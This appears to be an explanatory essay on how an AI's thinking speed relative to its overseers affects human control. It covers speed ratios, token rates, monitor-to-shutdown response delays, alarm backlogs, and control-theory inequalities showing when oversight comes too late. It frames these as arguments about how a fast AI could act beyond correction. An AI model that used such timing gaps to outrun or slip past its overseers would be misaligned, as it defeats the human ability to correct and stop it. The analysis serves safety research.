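# Thinking speed and control: what follows if an AI thinks slower or faster than the people overseeing it

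## What does it mean for an AI to think faster or slower than a person?

Relative thinking speed is how fast an AI system reasons compared with the people who oversee it. It matters for safety because people need time to notice that something is going wrong and stop the machine before it does harm. The mathematician Norbert Wiener made a version of this point in 1960. Later writers on AI risk have drawn from it the strong claim that speed alone could determine whether people can control a mind, even if its knowledge, skill and aims stay the same. On this view, a mind running at a thousandth of human speed could be harmless, since its overseers would have most of a day to examine each minute of its reasoning. At a thousand times human speed, the same mind might be beyond anyone's control, because it could do eleven months of planning while its overseers slept for one night.

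In *Slow motion videos as AI risk intuition pumps*, Critch (2022) asked readers to imagine AI systems all over the world deciding and acting ten million times faster than people. He used slow-motion film, in which a crowd looks almost like a still photograph, to show how people might appear to such systems. In the comments, he conceded that speed is neither necessary nor sufficient for danger, though he thought it was a big factor in many scenarios.

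### The speed ratio

The speed ratio, r, is how many times faster than a skilled person a system does the same piece of thinking. If the person needs ten hours and the system needs one, r is 10. If the system needs a hundred hours, r is 0.1. Thinking time is an amount of thought, measured by the hours a person would need for it; some writers call it subjective time. The conversion is simple:

clock time = thinking time ÷ r

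thinking time = r × clock time

| Speed ratio r | Clock time for one hour of thinking | Thinking time during eight hours of human sleep |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | about six weeks | 29 seconds |
| 1 | 1 hour | 8 hours |
| 10 | 6 minutes | 80 hours |
| 100 | 36 seconds | about a month |
| 1,000 | 3.6 seconds | about 11 months |
| 10,000 | 0.36 seconds | about 9 years |
| 1,000,000 | 3.6 milliseconds | about 900 years |

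The months and years in the last column are for a person thinking without a break. Someone who works office hours would need more than four times as long.

The best-known example of a large r comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage that Milan reproduces in *On the potential of superfast minds*. Bostrom imagines a whole brain emulation, a computer simulation of a human brain, running 10,000 times faster than the original. It reads a book in a few seconds and writes a doctoral thesis in an afternoon. When a friend drops a teacup, the emulation watches it fall for what feels like several hours, long enough to order another one, read some scientific papers and sleep a little. Several hours is an overestimate, because a cup that falls one metre lands in just under half a second, which would give the emulation about an hour and a quarter of thinking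 time. The thesis example is more plausible, since a four-hour afternoon would give it 40,000 hours of thought, or about twenty years of full-time work.

No system has a single r, because the ratio depends on the task. A comparison in the discussion under the essay *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* puts a fast typist at about one word a second and a 2024 language model at about twenty. For multiplying large whole numbers, the gap between computer and person is ten orders of magnitude or more. The ratio can also fall far below 1. In 1997 a chess program on an ordinary computer could match the best human players only if it had orders of magnitude more time than they had. So a value of r means something only when both sides do the same task to the same standard. For questions of control, the relevant tasks are things like making a plan or finding a weakness in software, rather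 than arithmetic.

Writers do not always use a consistent figure for how much faster an AI thinks than a person. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, defines powerful AI as working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. Later, in a single sentence, he describes systems as operating hundreds of times faster than people and as taking ten cognitive actions for every human one. If an overseer needed an hour to react, the AI would do the equivalent of ten hours of human thinking in that time at the lowest of these speeds, and several weeks at the highest.

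### Serial speed, latency, throughput and quality

"Fast" can describe several different properties of a machine, and an argument that holds for one of them may fail for another.

Serial speed is how quickly a chain of thought advances when each step depends on the one before it. Debugging a complicated program is often serial, because each repair exposes a new fault that makes sense only given the earlier ones. A language model also works serially. It writes one token at a time (a unit of text, about three quarters of an English word), and producing each token requires all the previous ones.

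The figure of ten million is wrong because it seems to come from dividing a processor's billion clock ticks per second by the hundred or so times per second that a neuron can fire, and a single tick does no useful thinking. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* estimates the speed of a model on a chip common at the time. The chip needs at least 4.5 microseconds for any matrix multiplication, the basic operation of a neural network, and about 100 microseconds for one that uses the hardware well. A large model might have a hundred layers with two such multiplications each, all in sequence, so a token takes about 20 milliseconds. The model therefore produces 50 tokens a second, which is not far from human reading speed. Faster hardware changes the result, but the clock rate is still a very poor guide to r.

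Latency is the delay between a request and the start of the reply. A clerk who answers the telephone on the first ring but takes all afternoon to work out the answer has low latency and low serial speed. A system can also do a lot of work and still be slow to reply. Bostrom noted in an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, that nobody can hold a real-time conversation with "the scientific community", even though it does a lot of work.

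Throughput is the total work per hour of all the running copies of a system together. A copy is one running instance of a model, and many copies can run from the same trained weights (the numbers fixed by training). *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study of how AI developers delegate research to their own systems, reports that OpenAI ran around 10,000 coordinated agents for 88 hours to attack the Navier–Stokes problem, an open question in mathematics. The agents produced 130 billion tokens, which would take one person some 3,500 to 4,500 years to read full-time. Each agent averaged about 41 tokens a second, an ordinary pace for a language model. A single agent at that pace would have needed about a century to produce the same total, which was so large because ten thousand agents ran at once.

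Throughput cannot always replace serial speed. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, explains that it would not count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could solve them in an hour. The debugging job cannot be divided up in that way.

Quality of thought is what a mind can work out given unlimited time. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years, would reach any human insight. He called a human-equivalent mind that runs faster "weak superhumanity" and minds that think better "strong superhumanity", and he considered the difference profound.

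Speed and quality are hard to separate in real systems. Engineers can make a language model produce text faster by giving it fewer layers, but the text gets worse. The thought experiment about one mind at two speeds holds quality fixed, so it isolates the effect of speed better than any comparison between two real products could.

### Three forms of superintelligence

*Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, describes his three forms of superintelligence. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects and does best on work that can be split into parallel parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual tasks that people cannot do in practice, just as people can do tasks that other animals cannot. The guide compares the three forms to ways a baker can improve: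 baking a cake faster, baking more cakes or baking better ones. Bostrom thinks each form could eventually build the others, so they differ much less in what they could ultimately achieve than in what they can do directly.

One person at r = 10 and ten people at normal speed both do ten hours of thinking per hour, but speed and numbers are not interchangeable. In the guide's example of looking up a fact on the internet, the fast person finds it ten times sooner than one person at normal speed would, while the ten people find it only a little sooner. A fast mind can do a group's work one part after another, without the communication a group needs, but a group cannot imitate a fast mind when each step depends on the last. The guide therefore suggests that a speed superintelligence can do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything, except possibly when the collective's members know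 different things.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* takes nearly the opposite view on measurement and recommends throughput as the more sensible general yardstick. It argues that if all the world's AI systems did far more computation than all the world's brains, machine cognition would have become faster in an important sense. That seems right for total output. For control, however, serial speed determines how far a single plan can advance between human checks, while throughput determines how much activity there is to check. The speed ratio defined above applies to a single chain of thought.

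### Control and the response delay

The comparison also depends on how quickly the overseer can respond. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from loss of control through speed* (x-risk is short for existential risk) illustrates this with a car's stopping distance. That distance includes the ground the car covers before the driver reacts as well as the braking itself, so even perfect brakes won't help a driver who has no time to press them. Similarly, people controlling a machine need time to notice a problem, understand it, decide what to do and act. The sum of these times is the response delay.

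Pistillo and colleagues propose that AI companies report a similar sum of delays: from the system's action to the alarm, from the alarm to human review, and from review to remedy. They cite a case disclosed by OpenAI, in which its automated monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, a person began to review it three minutes later, and the company stopped the run two and a half hours after that. Nearly nine tenths of the delay came after the human review began.

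Multiplying the response delay by r gives the thinking time a system has before anyone stops it. A delay of two hours and 48 minutes gives ten seconds of thought at r = 0.001, 28 hours at r = 10, and 2,800 hours at r = 1,000, which is about a year and a half of full-time work. These figures are upper limits, since a system may spend much of the delay waiting for a program to finish or a person to answer.

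The response delay also varies, growing when alarms arrive faster than people can read them. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident that sets off 5,000 alarms at a company whose staff can review about 50 cases a week. At that rate the backlog would last nearly two years, though they allow that reviewers could probably speed up in an emergency. In other cases, the harm may come too soon for people to respond. Bokkasam and Durgalakshmi (2026), in *Governing at Machine Speed*, cite a report of intruders using AI to move from one computer to the next inside a network in 27 seconds. They argue that a process in which a person must "notice, evaluate, escalate, and act" cannot be completed in that time. The remedy they propose is an untested design, but their point about timing does not depend on it.

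According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a reviewer needs not only time but also usable evidence, the authority to intervene and some means of changing the outcome, and without these approval becomes largely a formality. If nobody understands how a machine works, or nobody has the power to switch it off, people could lack control over it at any value of r, even if it is slow.

### Thinking fast and improving fast

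People who say "AI is moving too fast" usually mean how quickly the technology is improving, not how quickly an AI thinks. AI Impacts separates four kinds of speed that could weaken human control: AI systems acting faster than the people they replace, new AI systems arriving quickly, AI producing other technologies such as weapons quickly, and society changing quickly as a result. Only the first concerns r. Bostrom's book makes a similar division, covering forms of superintelligence in one chapter and how fast a human-level AI might become superintelligent in the next, as *Superintelligence 6*, the next guide in the same series, explains.

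METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, is easily mistaken for a measure of speed. It is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and Pistillo and colleagues put the doubling of capabilities at roughly four months by late 2026. METR stresses that the horizon measures how difficult a task is, not how long the AI spends on it. A model's time horizon could double while r stayed the same, and moving the model to faster chips would raise r without making it more capable.

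An AI's thinking speed can affect the pace of AI progress when AI systems do AI research, since faster thinkers may produce better successors sooner. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) raises the question of what happens once AI builds AI faster than anyone can check. Even then, the two speeds are problems for different people. Legislators and safety testers work over months and years, so they can't keep up with rapid progress. The engineer on duty may have only minutes to act, and falls behind when r is high.

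## How fast do today's AI systems think compared with people?

Today's language models write text roughly ten to forty times faster than people. They lose much of that lead when they reason at length before answering, and on a whole project a single copy of a model may work no faster than a skilled person. Each of these comparisons depends on which human speed is used, because people respond, speak and make decisions at quite different speeds.

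### How quickly people respond and speak

People come close to their fastest in ordinary conversation. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers et al., 2009) examined the timing of replies in ten languages, from those of traditional indigenous communities to major world languages. In all ten, speakers avoided talking over one another and kept the silences between turns short. The average gap was 208 milliseconds, ranging from 7 in Japanese to 469 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*.

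The average gap between speakers depends on which conversations researchers record and how they measure the gaps. *Timing in turn-taking and its implications for processing models of language* lists older studies of English with average gaps of 410 to 480 milliseconds, while Stivers and colleagues found 236. In one study of Dutch, the average speaker starts slightly after the other person has finished, and in another, slightly before. *Human turn-taking development* cites a newer study of 24 languages with an average of only 59 milliseconds. So 200 milliseconds is a reasonable but rough figure.

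People keep the gap between speakers short by planning their reply while the other person is still talking, because the gap is too short to think up an answer. According to *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language*, 200 milliseconds is about the fastest that people can respond to a signal they are expecting. Finding a word and preparing to say it takes more than 600 milliseconds, and putting together a sentence from scratch takes well over a second.

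*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) uses about 160 words a minute, the recommended rate for English presentations, as its figure for speech, and 120 for an advanced typist. Most people type much more slowly. A Finnish study of 168,000 volunteers found an average of 51 words a minute (The New York Times, 2024).

### The estimate of ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister, neuroscientists at the California Institute of Technology, used bits per second to compare activities as different as typing and solving puzzles. One bit is enough to settle a yes-or-no question. They worked out how many different things a person could have done in a given time, ignoring differences that don't matter to the task. A typist who hits a key slightly harder still produces the same letter, so the extra force carries no information.

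For the advanced typist, the calculation is:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

English is so predictable that a reader can often guess the next letter, so each character carries only about one bit of information. Expert typists depend on this predictability and slow down sharply when typing random letters.

To test whether finger speed limits how fast people appear to think, Zheng and Meister looked at people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A recent record holder studied the cube for about 5.5 seconds before putting on the blindfold. Identifying one of the cube's possible arrangements takes about 65 bits, so he took in roughly 12 bits per second without needing to move quickly. The record holder for memorising a shuffled pack of cards managed about 18 bits per second, and the winner of a five-minute contest to memorise ones and zeros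 managed about 5.

Ten bits per second is only a rough summary of these results. Zheng and Meister's table runs from about 5 to 50, with reading at 28 to 45 and recognising objects at 30 to 50. For speech, it includes one study's figure of 39, although their own calculation for an English narrator gives 13. A threefold difference doesn't matter much to their main puzzle, which is why people act on so little of the billion or so bits per second that their senses take in, but it matters more when judging whether an AI is ten or thirty times faster than a person.

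Other researchers have questioned what the estimate leaves out. Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, told The New York Times that it ignores the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would raise the figure enormously. He still found the argument convincing for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026), in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, points out that someone solving the cube chooses a turn only a few times per second, but the estimate doesn't count the precise coordination of muscles, touch and sight needed to carry it out. Jiang also notes that all the existing measurements come from people acting through their bodies, so they can't rule out a faster internal stream of plans or meanings. How large that stream might be is still unknown.

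The estimate's narrowness is mostly an advantage for questions of control, because an overseer deciding whether to stop a machine is doing the kind of slow, deliberate work that the estimate covers. The same measure works for a language model's text. A token is about three quarters of a five-letter word, so it carries a little under four bits. The 10,000 OpenAI agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem each averaged about 41 tokens a second, or roughly 150 bits per second, 15 times the advanced typist's rate.

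Zheng and Meister expect that engineers will one day redesign roads for "machines with cognition at kilobits/s". Clark quoted the passage in his newsletter, *Import AI 384*, and called the difference in thinking speed the best argument for AI risk. A single stream of text, measured the same way as typing, would reach one kilobit per second at about 270 tokens a second.

### Why neurons and processors give the wrong ratio

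Comparing a processor's clock speed with a neuron's firing rate is a misleading way to measure how much faster AI systems think than people. A processor's clock ticks two billion times a second and a neuron fires 200 times a second, which gives a ratio of ten million. The error becomes clear when we trace how a single word is produced.

A person speaking at 160 words a minute takes 0.375 seconds per word, which is long enough for a neuron to fire 75 times. The chip in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* ticks 1.41 billion times a second and takes 20 milliseconds per token, which is 28 million ticks per token, or about 38 million per word. The chip ticks about seven million times as fast as the neuron fires, but it uses about 500,000 times as many ticks per word as the neuron has firings. Dividing seven million by 500,000 shows that the AI produces words about 14 times as fast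 as the person speaks.

The chip needs so many ticks because a large model performs between 100 billion and a trillion arithmetic operations for every token. The chip also spends much of its time waiting for data. Reading from its nearest memory takes about 30 ticks, and reading from the next level takes 200 to 350. The brain's parts are far slower, but vast numbers of them work at the same time.

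The speed of one part is a poor guide to the speed of the whole. According to Zheng and Meister's figures, a typical neuron in the outer layer of the brain transmits about 10 bits per second, the same rate as the behaviour of the entire person.

*Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* also compares total computing power, but reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that language models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense. It uses an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, which would be enough to run one of those models at between 1,000 and 10,000 tokens a second. But nobody speaks or reasons at thousands of words a second, whatever the capacity of their brain.

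### Why a model writes one token at a time

A language model first processes the request and then generates the reply. Because all the words in the request are available from the start, the chip can process many of them in parallel. Processing the request accounts for much of the delay before the reply begins.

The model then writes the reply one token at a time. It calculates how likely each possible token is to come next, selects one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Extra chips can make each step faster, but the steps must still happen in order.

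*Ultra Instinct*, a July 2025 essay about robots and AI assistants, puts the delay before the first token at about half a second for a large model and 200 to 400 milliseconds for a smaller one. It gives half a second to a second for voice assistants. These are the author's own rough figures, and they are more than a year old. If they are right, voice assistants then took about two to five times as long as people to begin a reply. They waited for the speaker to finish, while people plan their reply as they listen.

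### Memory, batching and the price of speed

To produce a token, a chip has to fetch the model's weights from memory. When the chip is serving only one user, fetching them often takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose a model has 100 billion weights of one byte each, or 100 gigabytes in total. If the memory delivers three terabytes a second, fetching all the weights takes a thirtieth of a second. The model can then produce at most 30 tokens a second, however quickly the chip multiplies.

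Engineers have several ways to raise that limit. They can divide the weights among eight chips, so that each fetches an eighth of them. In the example this would allow up to 240 tokens a second, though the time the chips spend exchanging results would lower that rate. They can store each weight less precisely, or design the model to use only some of its weights for each token. They can also use a small model to predict the next few tokens and the large one to check all the predictions in a single round, which saves time whenever the predictions are right.

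Specialised chips can run models even faster by keeping the weights in memory on the processor. This memory is much faster, but there is less of it, so a large model needs a lot of silicon. In the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one participant expected such chips, including those made by Cerebras, to let a model think drastically faster than a person because of their much lower latency, rather than a huge increase in total arithmetic.

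All of this is expensive because it conflicts with batching, the main way of making language models cheap. In batching, a chip fetches some weights once and uses them to work on tokens for many users at the same time. In the single-chip example, one user gets 30 tokens a second. With 64 users, each would still get about 30, and the chip could produce nearly 2,000 tokens a second in total. The gains are limited because the arithmetic eventually becomes the bottleneck, and because the chip also has to fetch a separate stored record of the earlier text for each conversation.

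An operator therefore has to choose between serving many people cheaply and serving a few people quickly. Suppose that a group of chips costs $24 an hour to run, and can give either 50 tokens a second to each of 100 users or 200 tokens a second to each of four. The first arrangement produces 18 million tokens an hour at $1.33 per million, while the second produces about 2.9 million an hour at $8.33 per million. Users in the second get their answers four times as quickly, but each token costs about six times as much. These figures are invented, but they show why a company would charge extra for a fast mode even if it used the same model.

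In the same discussion, an engineer who works on AI chips proposed a design that ignores cost and gives every weight its own multiplying circuit. A model with 175 billion weights would need about 310,000 times as many of these circuits as an H100, a leading AI chip of the time, has. The engineer estimated that each layer could run a million times faster than its equivalent in the brain.

Another participant objected that such a machine would be too big. A single chip with 10<sup>15</sup> multiplying circuits, enough for a much larger model, would cover about two square kilometres, and a signal at the speed of light could cross it only about 300,000 times a second. The engineer proposed dividing the work among thousands of smaller chips, with each group handling one layer. That would keep the chips busy, but each token would still have to pass through every layer before the next token could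 start. The engineer also conceded that companies would have little reason to build the machine, since they can make more money from the same silicon if many users share it.

### What hidden reasoning does to the lead

At 100 tokens a second, a model writes about 4,500 words a minute, or 28 times as fast as someone giving a presentation speaks. The figure for OpenAI's agents, 41 tokens a second, is more useful because it comes from real work in 2026. That is about 1,850 words a minute, 12 times the speed of speech and 36 times the speed of an average typist.

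An AI agent also writes faster than anyone can read. Zheng and Meister's reading rates correspond to about 340 to 540 words a minute, if they convert to words in the same way as their typing rate. Those rates are fast, and a more common rule of thumb is 250. Even at 540 words a minute, someone checking one agent's output would need more than three hours to read what it wrote in an hour.

But the text that a user sees may be only a small part of what the model writes. Many models produce a long stretch of hidden reasoning before they answer, and they produce it at the same rate as everything else. The time to a finished answer is therefore:

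answer time = initial delay + (hidden tokens + visible tokens) ÷ tokens per second

A person needs 28 seconds to say a reply of 75 words, or 100 tokens. A model writing 100 tokens a second needs one second, so it is 28 times as fast. If the model first writes 2,000 tokens of hidden reasoning, it takes 21 seconds and is only 1.3 times as fast as the person. At the agents' 41 tokens a second, the reasoning and reply take 51 seconds, which makes the model slower than the person, at 0.55 times the speed. An initial delay of half a second would hardly change these results.

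This comparison is somewhat unfair to the model because it includes the model's thinking time but none for the person. If the person needed ten minutes to think before speaking, they would take almost ten and a half minutes in total, and the model's speed ratio would go back up to 12. At 41 tokens a second, the two would finish together if the person thought for about 23 seconds first. Tokens per second alone can't give a speed ratio, because the ratio also depends on how much human thought the hidden tokens replace and whether they improve the answer.

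### A whole project: the port of Bun

The most detailed comparison on a large job comes from programming. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes using Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun, a program for running JavaScript, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig code. Sumner wanted to use Rust because it prevents some of the memory errors that had been causing crashes.

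Sumner organised copies of Claude into small groups. One copy wrote or repaired some code, two others looked for mistakes, and another corrected them. At the peak, about 64 copies ran at once. The work took 11 days in May 2026, ending when Sumner merged the new code into Bun's main version. The copies wrote 690 million tokens, and the job would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

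The system was about 33 times faster than the team in calendar time. But the engineers would not have worked at night or at weekends. If each of the three worked 2,000 hours in a year, the job would take 6,000 hours of skilled human work. The system finished in 264 hours, so it did about 23 hours of human work per hour.

On Sumner's estimate, the project was quick because many copies worked at once, and a single copy may have been slower than a person. If 64 copies ran all the time, they worked almost 17,000 hours between them, and each did in an hour only what would take a human engineer about 0.36 hours. The true figure may be higher, because 64 was the peak and the record of changes shows some quiet periods. But a copy would have matched a human engineer only if an average of about 23 or fewer had been running.

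Judging by the token count, the copies also seem to have spent much of their time on things other than writing. Together they produced about 730 tokens a second, or 11 for each of 64 copies, about a quarter of the rate of OpenAI's agents. They had to read a lot of code and often had to wait for other programs. At one point a single slow search could freeze the computer's disk for minutes, and some of Bun's tests took more than a minute to run.

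At their peak, the copies wrote about 1,300 lines a minute. At that pace they could have written the million or so lines in the final change in 13 hours. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that the translation itself took about two days and repairing the compiler errors about 12 hours. Most of the remaining time went into making the program work. Two days after the first full run of the tests on Bun's shared test machines, the failing test files had fallen from 972 to 23, but getting every test to pass on Linux alone took another day and a half.

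There are good reasons not to generalise from this project. The estimate of a year is Sumner's own, and no human team did the job for comparison. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, and he was testing one of its unreleased models. The task suited a large group of copies unusually well, because they could translate 1,448 files in parallel and run the results through a test suite with more than a million checks. Sumner also spent most of the 11 days watching the work and correcting the process. After the merge, the team found and fixed 19 new faults, and in early July the Rust version was still available only as a preview.

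### What time horizons show about speed

METR's time horizons don't include the time the model took, so they can't show how fast it works compared with people, even though they rest on many tasks that skilled people have also done. Of two models with the same ten-hour horizon, one might take ten minutes and the other twenty hours to finish a task that takes a skilled person ten hours, which would give them speed ratios of 60 and 0.5.

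Turning these results into speed ratios would require timing the models and allowing for their failures. If a model needs an hour for each attempt at a task that takes a person ten hours, its ratio seems to be 10. But if each attempt has a 50% chance of success, even after earlier failures, the model needs two attempts on average. If a person also spends an hour checking each attempt, the average total is four hours and the ratio falls to 2.5.

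The horizon still affects how useful a high speed is. A model with a ratio of 100 would finish a ten-hour task in six minutes, but it would fail more than half the time on longer tasks. The engineer who proposed the million-fold machine argued similarly that the models of 2024 went wrong or got stuck within minutes, so running them faster would only have made them fail sooner. This objection weakens as horizons grow, because a model can then make good use of much more thinking time at the same number of tokens per second.

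### Speed ratios by activity

The ratios below compare people and AI systems on the same activity as far as possible. The text speeds use the average of 41 tokens a second from OpenAI's agents, and the figures for the Bun port assume a working year of 2,000 hours.

| Activity | Person | AI system | Speed ratio | Measured or estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplying 32-bit whole numbers | – | – | 10 billion or more | Estimated in the discussion under *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* |
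| Writing text, compared with average typing | 51 words a minute | 1,850 words a minute | 36 | Both measured |
| Writing text, compared with speech | 160 words a minute | 1,850 words a minute | 12 | AI measured; human figure is a recommended speaking rate |
| Starting a spoken reply | 0.2 seconds | 0.5 to 1 second | 0.2 to 0.4 | Human measured; AI estimated in 2025 by *Ultra Instinct* |
| Giving a 75-word answer, with 2,000 hidden tokens and no human preparation | 28 seconds | 51 seconds | 0.55 | Estimated, with an assumed number of hidden tokens |
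| Giving the same answer after ten minutes of human thought | 10.5 minutes | 51 seconds | 12 | Estimated, with an assumed human thinking time |
| Porting Bun, all copies together | 6,000 hours | 264 hours | 23 | AI measured; human estimated from Sumner |
| Porting Bun, each copy | 6,000 hours | 17,000 copy-hours | 0.36 | Estimated, assuming that 64 copies ran throughout |

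## Why would a machine faster than its overseers be hard to control?

A machine faster than its overseers is hard to control because they correct it using information about what it was doing some time ago. The correction still fits if little has changed since then, but if a lot has changed, the correction may have no effect or make things worse. This can happen even if the machine is no more intelligent than its overseers.

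### Wiener's argument

Wiener's 1960 *Science* article, *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, disputed the common belief that nothing can come out of a machine that its makers did not put in, and that people can therefore always step in and change what it does. His counterexample was an IBM program that played checkers. It reviewed past games and adjusted how much weight it gave to factors such as the number of pieces and their freedom to move. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, it could beat the man who had programmed it, using tactics he had not foreseen.

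Wiener accepted that people might eventually understand every part of a machine's behaviour, but he argued that they might take longer to understand it than the machine took to act. Their criticism might then come long after it could make a difference. He compared them to a driver whose car hits a wall before he can react. The machine only has to be faster than people at the task in hand for this to happen, and machines were already much faster at many tasks in 1960.

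Wiener also thought that the power to stop a machine was not enough, because control depends on feedback. In *Cybernetics* (1948), he had explained feedback with the example of picking up a pencil. The nervous system needs constant reports of how far the hand still has to go, and without them the person can't complete the movement, a condition called ataxia. In the 1960 article, he described a patient with ataxia who has healthy muscles but can't stand up because he doesn't receive signals about his body's position. The overseer of a very fast machine could similarly have a working off switch but not know when to use it until too late.

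One of Wiener's examples involves no fast thinking. A bottle factory runs on a program for maximum production, and its owner goes bankrupt because he learns six months too late that he should have stopped. Bottles pile up slowly, but the owner is even slower to learn that nobody is buying them. Control therefore depends on how the overseer's delay compares with the time the machine takes to do damage. The overseer may act too late because the machine thinks fast or because he isn't paying attention.

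Wiener concluded from this that if a machine acts too quickly and irrevocably for anyone to intervene, people need to be sure beforehand that the purpose they have given it is the one they really want. People usually get by with rough instructions because they can correct the result, but with such a machine they would have no chance to fix a badly chosen goal.

### Samuel's refutation

Arthur Samuel, the IBM researcher who had written the checkers program, published a refutation in *Science* that September. In passages quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he insists that a machine is not a genie and has no will. He argues that, apart from occasional malfunctions, a machine puts out only what people have put in. Any intentions it seems to have, he says, are the programmer's own or follow from them by rules the programmer specified. The dispute reached the newspapers,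 and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces headlines from both sides.

Samuel's reply reasonably answers one part of Wiener's article. Wiener compared intelligent machines to the educated Greek slaves of ancient Rome, who must often have dominated their less intelligent masters. The comparison is misleading if a machine has no wishes of its own.

However, the argument about timing doesn't depend on the machine having a will. The bottle factory makes too many bottles because it does exactly what its owner programmed it to do. Samuel was right that the checkers program's moves followed from rules he had written, but he still couldn't predict them, and he lost to the program. A programmer may be able to trace every intermediate goal back to a rule, but may not finish until after the machine has acted. These passages contain no answer to that problem.

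Samuel didn't change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called the technology "neither a myth nor a threat to man". In notes on one of Wiener's earlier papers, Samuel (1981) described Wiener's later worries as almost paranoid and said they had turned out to be largely unjustified. In the same notes, he wrote that the computer had a million-fold speed advantage over the brain, but only to explain why computers would take over more human work. That figure compares components rather than thinking, but on Wiener's argument even a much smaller advantage would be a reason for concern.

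Two decades without a disaster are some evidence that the danger Wiener described was not close in 1960. They are weaker evidence against his reasoning, because most computers of that period produced results for people to read and act on, and a machine that relies on people to carry out its decisions can't act much faster than they do.

### The delay inequality

Wiener's argument can be written as an inequality. Control fails when:

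response delay > time to irreversible harm

Both times start when the problem begins, whether or not there is anything to see yet. The speed ratio r affects the right-hand side. Suppose that causing the harm takes a certain amount of thinking time, plus some time for things that the machine can't hurry, such as a delivery:

time to irreversible harm = thinking time ÷ r + waiting time

Suppose a harmful plan needs 1,000 hours of thought and no waiting, and the overseers need two hours and 48 minutes to respond, as OpenAI did in the case described earlier. At r = 100 the plan takes ten hours, which leaves them more than seven hours to spare. At r = 1,000 it takes one hour, so they respond too late, as they would at any r above about 357. But if the plan also involves waiting a day for a delivery, they can respond in time at any value of r, provided that they notice the problem when it starts.

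The inequality applies best to irreversible acts, such as publishing a secret or launching a missile. If people can undo the damage, a late response only leaves them more to repair.

### Correcting a growing problem on old information

Many problems grow without a single point of no return, and people try to correct them repeatedly. Late corrections can then make things worse, as when someone steering a boat reacts too slowly, turns too far, and has to turn back even further.

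Control theory, the branch of engineering that deals with keeping systems steady, has a simple equation for this:

x′(t) = a·x(t) − k·x(t − τ)

Here x is the size of the error and x′ is how quickly it is changing. The first term on the right makes the error grow at the rate a if nobody does anything, like a debt gathering interest. The second term is the overseers' correction, which has strength k and depends on the error's size a time τ ago, because that is their latest information.

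The correction has to be stronger than the growth, so k must be larger than a. But if k is too large, the overseers keep pushing against an error that has already shrunk, and they create a new one in the opposite direction. The longer the delay, the narrower the range of strengths that work:

| Growth rate × delay (aτ) | Correction strengths that make the error die away |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | between 1 and 15 times a |
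| 0.5 | between 1 and 2.5 times a |
| 0.9 | between 1 and 1.17 times a |
| 1 or more | none |

The limit comes from the strongest correction that doesn't make things worse. At that strength, the error swings back and forth forever without growing or shrinking. If ω is the frequency of the swings, the equation gives a = k·cos(ωτ) and ω = k·sin(ωτ). Dividing the second by the first gives:

tan(ωτ) ÷ (ωτ) = 1 ÷ (aτ)

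The tangent of an angle between zero and a right angle is larger than the angle in radians. The left side is therefore greater than 1, which is possible only if aτ is less than 1. *Stabilization of nonautonomous linear parabolic equations with inputs subject to time-delay* (2025) uses the same equation to show that no correction strength will work once the delay reaches 1/a.

Suppose a problem doubles every day. Its growth rate is ln 2, or 0.693 per day, so the longest tolerable delay is 1 ÷ 0.693 = 1.44 days, or about 35 hours. If the whole process runs 100 times faster, the limit falls to about 21 minutes, and at 1,000 times faster it falls to about two minutes. Overseers with a delay of two hours and 48 minutes would lose control at a speed-up of about 12. In practice they would lose it sooner, because close to the limit they would have to choose the strength of their correction almost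 perfectly.

The same arithmetic applies to physical balance. *Fundamental Limitations* (2019), a university lecture on control from Automatic Control LTH, gives the example of a bicycle whose lean grows at a rate of about 2.6 per second, which means that it doubles roughly every quarter of a second. The bicycle and its steering must together respond at least that fast. *To react or not to react?* (2014), a study of people balancing a stick on a computer screen, finds that the tilt multiplies by e<sup>delay ÷ time scale</sup> during the response delay, where the time scale is how long the stick takes to fall about 2.7 times further from upright. With a delay of a tenth of the time scale, the tilt grows by only about 11%, which hardly matters, but with a delay of five times the time scale, it grows almost 150-fold.

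### What the equation leaves out

In the equation, people adjust their correction continuously and cannot shut the machine down. An overseer who can shut it down needs to act only once. If the problem that doubles daily remains fixable until it has grown a thousandfold, that overseer has about ten days to act instead of 35 hours. At 100 times the speed, the overseer has about two hours and 24 minutes, so a response that took two hours and 48 minutes would come slightly too late.

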